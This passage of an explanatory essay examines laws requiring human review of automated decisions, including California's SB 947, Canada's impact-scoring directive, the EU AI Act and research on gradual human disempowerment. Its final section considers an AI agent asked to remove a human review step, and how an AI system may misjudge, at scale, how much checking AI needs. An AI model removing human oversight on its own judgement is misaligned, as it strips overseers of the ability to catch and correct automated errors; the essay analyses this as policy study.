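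A more direct test would compare flights with different numbers of pilots. In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a study of a proposal to leave one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. It concluded that, with current cockpits, there was too little evidence that this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The problems included the lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the resting pilot being groggy after waking, and nobody being there to check the lone pilot's actions.

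Flight 043 fits the concern about cross-checking, since the third pilot noticed the dive while the captain was looking down. But a failure to prove that one pilot is as safe as two doesn't show how much safety the second pilot adds. The proposal also concerned the cruise, while the trouble on all three 737 MAX flights began just after take-off, when both pilots would have been on duty. And the study didn't compare having two pilots with having none. Airliners don't carry passengers without pilots, so nobody can count how many of those 49 million flights would have ended badly if the automation had had to deal with the malfunction alone.

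## Writing rules about where a person must stay involved

Aviation regulators can't test passenger flights without pilots, but they still have to decide how many pilots to require. Many other rules that keep a person involved also have to be written before there is good evidence. Employers, officials and judges then have to apply them to cases the writers never saw.

Rule-makers can set a rule's scope by listing subjects, by scoring the features of each decision, or by stating a general standard. These methods differ mainly in who judges the features and when. A legislature that lists subjects judges the features once for everyone. With a score, an organisation judges them for each project. With a general standard, the people who build and run a system judge them first, and a regulator or court may later disagree.

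### Naming subjects

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its central provision forbids employers to "rely solely on an ADS" when they discipline or dismiss workers, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). The term ADS, short for automated decision system, covers most software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, classify or recommend.

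An employer could satisfy that provision with a manager who signs whatever the software recommends. The law therefore also requires employers who "primarily" rely on the software to have a person corroborate the decision. They may not use the software's output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law does not define "primarily relies". An employer could claim that the software was only one factor among many, but once someone shows that the employer used it, the employer must prove either that claim or compliance.

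The law is weakest where it lets the person corroborate the decision with either the data behind the software's output or other information, such as personnel files and witness interviews. Suppose a faulty badge reader records a worker as absent for six days, and the software recommends dismissing her. A reviewer who checks the badge records will find the same six absences and corroborate the mistake, but one who asks her supervisor will learn that she was at work. The law accepts either check, although only the supervisor's answer is independent of the faulty data.

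Dismissal is still a sensible decision to choose for human review. If the reviewer hesitates, the worker keeps her job for another week, which is usually a safe default. The worker can also often supply facts that the software lacks. The legislature could write a rule that benefits from both features without mentioning them.

Rules that name the subjects they cover can treat similar decisions differently. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and contractors as well as employees. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that he objected to its "overly broad restrictions" and its notice requirements for even harmless tools. If software wrongly marks someone as unreliable, SB 947 requires a human check before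 a worker loses her job but not before an applicant is rejected. That difference is the result of a political compromise, not of catch rates or false overrides.

Commitments on nuclear weapons also specify what humans must be involved in, and the choice of noun affects how much they cover. In November 2024, according to the White House's account of their meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had gone further, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use.

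Petrov informed such decisions but didn't make them. The 2022 wording would not allow a state to replace everyone in roles like his with software, but the 2024 commitment would, as long as a leader gave the final order. Neither text is a treaty, and neither gives other countries a way to check compliance.

### Scoring features

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Canada's federal government assigns each automated system one of four impact levels before using it. In the 2023 version, Level I decisions often have effects that are "reversible and brief", while Level IV decisions often have effects that are "irreversible and perpetual". The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

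The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025. Its consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept that sentence. It also proposed that, at the higher impact levels, people review the system's output for "accuracy and appropriateness" and that, at the lower levels, they take part in quality checks and be able to override the system.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision. Adding a nominal human therefore doesn't avoid the directive, whereas it could avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions.

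Officials find the level with a questionnaire. The version in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, works like this:

1. Officials answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.
2. They answer 41 questions about protective measures, such as consultation, audit trails and data testing, worth up to 77 points.
3. If they earn at least 80% of the points for protective measures, they deduct 15% from the risk score.
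4. They express the result as a percentage of 169. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75%, and Level IV covers the rest.

The 20 questions about impact cover reversibility among other things and are worth 52 points in total, while the questions about data are worth 55. A system that scored the maximum for impact and type of decision but zero elsewhere would reach only 36%, which would put it at Level II and allow it to decide without a person. No real system is likely to score that way, but the example shows that a composite score can be low even when a system scores the maximum on the feature people associate with it.

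The deduction can also remove the requirement for human involvement. A system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which is Level III, but the deduction lowers it to 48%, which is Level II. This makes some sense, because better data may lower the error rate and so make a human check less valuable. But consultation also counts toward the deduction, and it doesn't change how often a system is wrong unless someone acts on the answers.

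### Two decisions under the Canadian rule

Suppose a department builds two systems. One proposes ending disability pensions for people who seem to have recovered. The other approves or refuses emergency payments for people who have fled a wildfire. All the scores below are invented except the maximums.

| Risk area | Maximum | Ending pensions | Emergency payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 14 | 16 |
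| System | 17 | 10 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Impact | 52 | 36 | 27 |
| Data | 55 | 33 | 40 |
| Total | 169 | 108 (64%) | 106 (63%) |

Both are at Level III, with or without the deduction, so an official has to make the final decision in both.

Review by a caseworker gives a good result for the pensions. The system proposes ending 1,000 pensions and is wrong about 80 of them. Each pension continues while a caseworker phones the pensioner and, if necessary, the pensioner's doctor. She catches 70% of the mistakes, which saves 56 people from wrongly losing their income, but she also overturns 3% of the correct decisions, or about 28.

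The same requirement does harm when applied to the emergency payments. The system decides 10,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. The officer has the same file as the software, no time to phone anyone, and a queue of families in motels. If she catches 30% of the errors and overturns 2% of the correct decisions, she fixes 30 errors and introduces 198 new ones. The number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 268, and everyone waits longer for money. The department could have recovered most overpayments later, but a later payment can't replace meals a family has already missed.

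The scores are nearly equal because the questionnaire measures how much is at stake and how sensitive the data is. Its risk areas don't cover how often the official would be right, what information she has that the software lacks, or what happens to people while they wait. At Level II, the department could have paid at once and checked a sample afterwards, which would have worked much better for the wildfire.

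### A general standard

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while the systems are in use. The oversight measures must fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The people overseeing a system must be able, as appropriate, to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop it "in a safe state".

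The Act still relies on lists to decide which systems are high-risk, and one of them includes systems used to dismiss workers. For listed systems, Article 14 leaves the form of oversight open, except when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exemptions for policing, migration and border control.

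These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

A standard like this could lead to the right rule in both Canadian examples, because a regulator could decide that effective oversight means a phone call before a pension decision and checking a sample of emergency payments afterwards. The wording also reflects more knowledge than most, since it mentions automation bias. But warning people about a bias may not remove it, just as a warning didn't help the drivers in Song and Wolfe's study spot rare hazards.

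Because the standard is flexible, a company building a system in 2027 also has to guess how a regulator will interpret "effectively" in 2029. It has an incentive to choose the cheapest arrangement it can defend, such as a training slide and a stop button. Another drawback is that the standard relies on a safe state, which exists for a hiring system but not for an aircraft in a dive.

### Which features can go into a rule

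A feature that predicts well can still make a poor legal test. For a good test, someone has to be able to see the feature before the decision, it should be hard to manipulate, and the person who scores it should have no interest in the result. The Canadian directive falls short on the last point, because the senior official responsible for a programme also has to complete its assessment. The department has to publish the result, but outside experts review the system only from Level II upwards. An official who scores a system too low can therefore avoid review by the experts most likely to notice the error.

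| Feature | Visible beforehand | Hard to manipulate | Scorer without an interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Only where someone has listed the signs | Poor: an agency can describe a new use as an old one | Rare: the developer usually holds the training data |
| Time available | Yes, for emergencies people can foresee | Fair: a designer can assume fast operators | Yes: an inspector can time ordinary staff in a drill |
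| Error rate | Only after testing or use | Poor: a vendor can choose easy test cases | Yes, if an auditor chooses the cases |
| Reversibility | Mostly | Fair: an agency can cite a backup that nobody has tried to restore | Yes: an outsider can try to restore it |
| Dependence on values | For known disputes | Poor: either side can call a dispute technical | Hardly anyone, though an elected body can decide openly |
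| Skill and independent evidence | Access, yes; good use of it, only from results | Fair: an employer can supply a file that nobody opens | Yes, with planted test cases |

Time does best, which may be why nuclear regulators could make a fixed number of minutes a design criterion. Skill and independent evidence do nearly as well, yet SB 947 makes independent evidence optional and the Canadian questionnaire omits it from the listed risks. A rule-maker looking for an easy improvement could start by requiring the reviewer to consult at least one source that the software didn't use.

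Novelty is a better predictor than its row suggests, because p and h can both be high when a case is new to the software but the person can understand it. But novelty is hard to define in a rule, because a list of new situations omits any that nobody foresaw, and a rule about "unusual cases" requires someone to decide on the spot which cases are unusual.

The Canadian instructions may even reverse the effect of novelty, because officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. A system that would score 100 points (59%, Level III) if officials knew everything about it would score 80 (47%, Level II) if they couldn't answer questions that account for 20 of those points. A department that knows little about a new kind of system is therefore less likely to have to involve a person. Officials have to repeat the assessment before launch, when they should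 know more, but some things about a new system become clear only in use.

Rule-makers can cover some kinds of novelty by requiring human involvement when specific events occur. They can require it for the first three months after launch, after each software update, or whenever an input falls outside the range in the training data. The hospital's faulty update would have triggered such a rule, but the unrecorded drug reaction would not have.

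Reversibility is easier to write into a rule. An inspector can test it by asking a department to restore a deleted file or reinstate a cancelled pension, and timing how long that takes. Legislators can also decide in advance how to treat hard cases. When the European Commission considers adding uses to the AI Act's high-risk list, Article 7 requires it to take into account how easily people can reverse an outcome, and to treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as not easily reversible.

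But reversibility affects only the costs in the gain formula. It gives no information about h or f, so it can't tell us whether an irreversible decision needs a person, a second sensor or a two-day delay. A mistake can also be reversed only if someone notices it, and an inspector won't learn whether anyone would by testing the undo button. A rule based on reversibility alone would have kept people in both the Soviet command post and the 737 MAX cockpit, without showing which of the two gave them a reasonable chance of correcting the machine.

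### Evidence for required oversight

Rule-makers who can't say which human checks work may be requiring many that don't. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. He found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and that most research suggests people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require.

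Green's other objection is that a human check makes bad software easier to adopt. Suppose a benefits agency would reject software that is wrong 2% of the time but accept software that is wrong 1% of the time. Then a law requires a caseworker to sign every decision, which reassures the agency enough to buy the worse software. If she catches 20% of the errors and never overturns a correct decision, 160 in 10,000 decisions will still be wrong, compared with 100 if the agency had used the better software and no caseworker. The requirement leaves people worse off even though she corrects some errors. Green adds that vendors and agencies can then blame her for the errors she misses.

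Green proposes "institutional oversight." An agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would first have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that the planned human oversight works. The agency could start using it only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. If an algorithm is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, Green thinks the agency should not use it, with or without a person involved.

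The EDPS reached similar doubts from a different direction. In 2025 it listed assumptions about oversight that it considers mistaken, including these:

- Systems will operate only in the conditions their designers expected.
- Systems will hand unusual cases to a person.
- Automation does not influence human judgement.
- A decision is not automated if a person supervises it.
- Operators have the authority to overrule the system.
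- People and machines work better together.

The fourth matters most for laws about "solely" automated decisions. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS recommends treating a system as if it operated alone wherever operators rely on it heavily. That would be a better test than whether a person signed off on the decision, and an auditor could apply it by comparing the decisions with the tool's recommendations. High agreement wouldn't prove heavy reliance, though, because officers who judge for themselves will also often agree with a tool that is usually right.

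The EDPS's example about authority comes from 2020, when England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change the algorithm, so its effective catch rate could have been zero even if its members had spotted every problem.

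Green's proposal may remove a weak safeguard and leave none in its place. He agrees that governments shouldn't simply abandon human oversight and rely on algorithms alone, but legislators could adopt only half of his proposal. A government that wants to cut costs could cite his evidence to dismiss the caseworkers, then never set up the public review. With the software that has a 2% error rate already in place, uncorrected errors would rise from 160 to 200.

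An agency could therefore keep the caseworker until it has either improved the software or shown that another safeguard catches more errors. The argument for waiting is weaker where a check does net harm, as with the wildfire payments, because each month of delay adds more wrong decisions. Green's demand for evidence is also hard to meet for rare emergencies. An agency can test reviewers on planted errors or in a simulator, but real emergencies happen too seldom to measure how well reviewers handle them.

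### The case for a fixed rule

All of this assumes that a human check should be judged by whether it improves the decisions it covers. A different argument concerns what happens when many organisations apply that test and each finds that it can do without people.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control of its institutions without any AI system seizing power or any person making a choice that looks unreasonable. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because people vote, buy things and complain, and partly because these institutions need people to function. A state that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks can't ignore them all. As AI does more of this work, institutions have less need to respond to people, and those that keep people on for other reasons are at a competitive disadvantage. The changes also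 reinforce one another, since companies that earn their money without workers can use it to influence laws.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A hundred offices each have one human step, and each saves 1 by removing it. The first few removals do little harm, because plenty of people elsewhere still know how to do the work and could take it back, but later removals do more. Suppose n removals do n²/50 of harm in total, spread evenly over all the offices.

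| Steps removed | Total saved | Total harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | +0.98 |
| 25 | 25 | 12.5 | +12.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | −100 |

Everyone does best if the removals stop at 25. But even the hundredth removal does about 4 of harm in total, and the office that makes it bears only 0.04 of that. Each office therefore gains by going ahead, and each could justify doing so with an honest calculation.

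A fixed rule prevents this because it applies regardless of the individual case. It will sometimes keep a person whose check makes decisions slightly worse, but its defenders can accept that in order to keep enough people involved. A fixed rule is also harder to weaken through a series of plausible exceptions, and outsiders can see whether an organisation has broken it. Being able to see this is especially valuable for nuclear weapons, since a rival government is unlikely to trust another state's private estimate of h and f.

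Kulveit and colleagues offer a theory supported by historical reasoning, but nobody has measured how much any particular human step contributes to human control. The model's result depends on the harm growing with each removal and falling mostly on others. If the harm were small and constant, the offices would be right to remove the checks. A regulator could also address the problem by capping the number of removals, which would let offices drop their worst checks first.

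Which people stay also matters. Keeping an official who approves 10,000 recommendations a year without reading them saves a job, but she couldn't run the service if the software had to be switched off, and she is in no position to refuse an improper order. If the purpose is to preserve human control, the rule should protect staff who still do some of the work themselves and have the authority to stop it. A rule that only requires a human to make the final decision doesn't ensure that staff have that experience or authority.

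### The case for judging each decision

People who prefer to use a decision's features to judge whether a person should be involved can point to the wildfire payments. A general principle of human control would leave those families worse off, and nobody consulted them about it. A fixed rule also goes out of date, because whether people or software do a task better can change within a few years, while a legislature may not return to the subject for a decade.

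Rule writers who look at features can also find options between a full check and no check, such as adding a delay, giving the reviewer a telephone and fewer cases, or having her check only the children's prescriptions. A rule that only requires a signature gives no one a reason to look for these improvements, and following it may use up the money for them.

But the organisation making the assessment usually wants a particular answer. It knows what a reviewer costs but can only guess at the disasters the reviewer might prevent. Even an honest manager will tend to give more weight to the known cost, and a dishonest one can choose guesses that support the answer the organisation wants. Independent scoring would help, as would publishing the estimates so that others could compare them with later results. The 2024 Canadian draft moved in this direction by proposing that outside experts review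 the impact assessment as well as the system, and that departments record every human override and use those records to find problems. If departments also recorded the outcomes, they could estimate both h and f.

### When the request goes to an AI system

Organisations increasingly ask AI agents to redesign their processes, which may include removing a human step. For example, a company might ask an agent to change its personnel software so that dismissals no longer wait for a manager's review.

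On the fixed-rule view, the agent should check whether the step is on a list of protected steps. If it is, the agent should decline to build that part and explain who can change the rule. In California from July 2027, the list will include a review that corroborates a dismissal, if the company relies primarily on the software. Even an excellent argument for an exception shouldn't change the agent's decision, because the rule is meant to stay in place through a long series of such arguments. If no rule protects the step, as with a second signature on stationery orders, the agent can help.

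On the other view, the agent should ask, as a good consultant would, how often the software is wrong, what information the manager has that the software lacks, how many of her overrides turned out well, and what happens to a worker if she is slow. If the answers support removal, the agent could build it as a trial that the company can reverse, with a random sample of cases still going to the manager. For the wildfire payments, the agent could draft the case for a different arrangement, but the department would have to change the assessment or the rule openly before the agent removed the officer's approval step.

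An AI system's judgement of how much checking AI systems need is also open to doubt. The system may miss the same errors as the software it is assessing, particularly if both come from the same developer, and would then underestimate p. Its developer may profit from removing the human check. A human consultant's misjudgement affects a few clients, but thousands of organisations may ask the same model the same question in the same month. If the model approves removal slightly too readily, it will make the same mistake in all of them, and no organisation will see how many others are affected.
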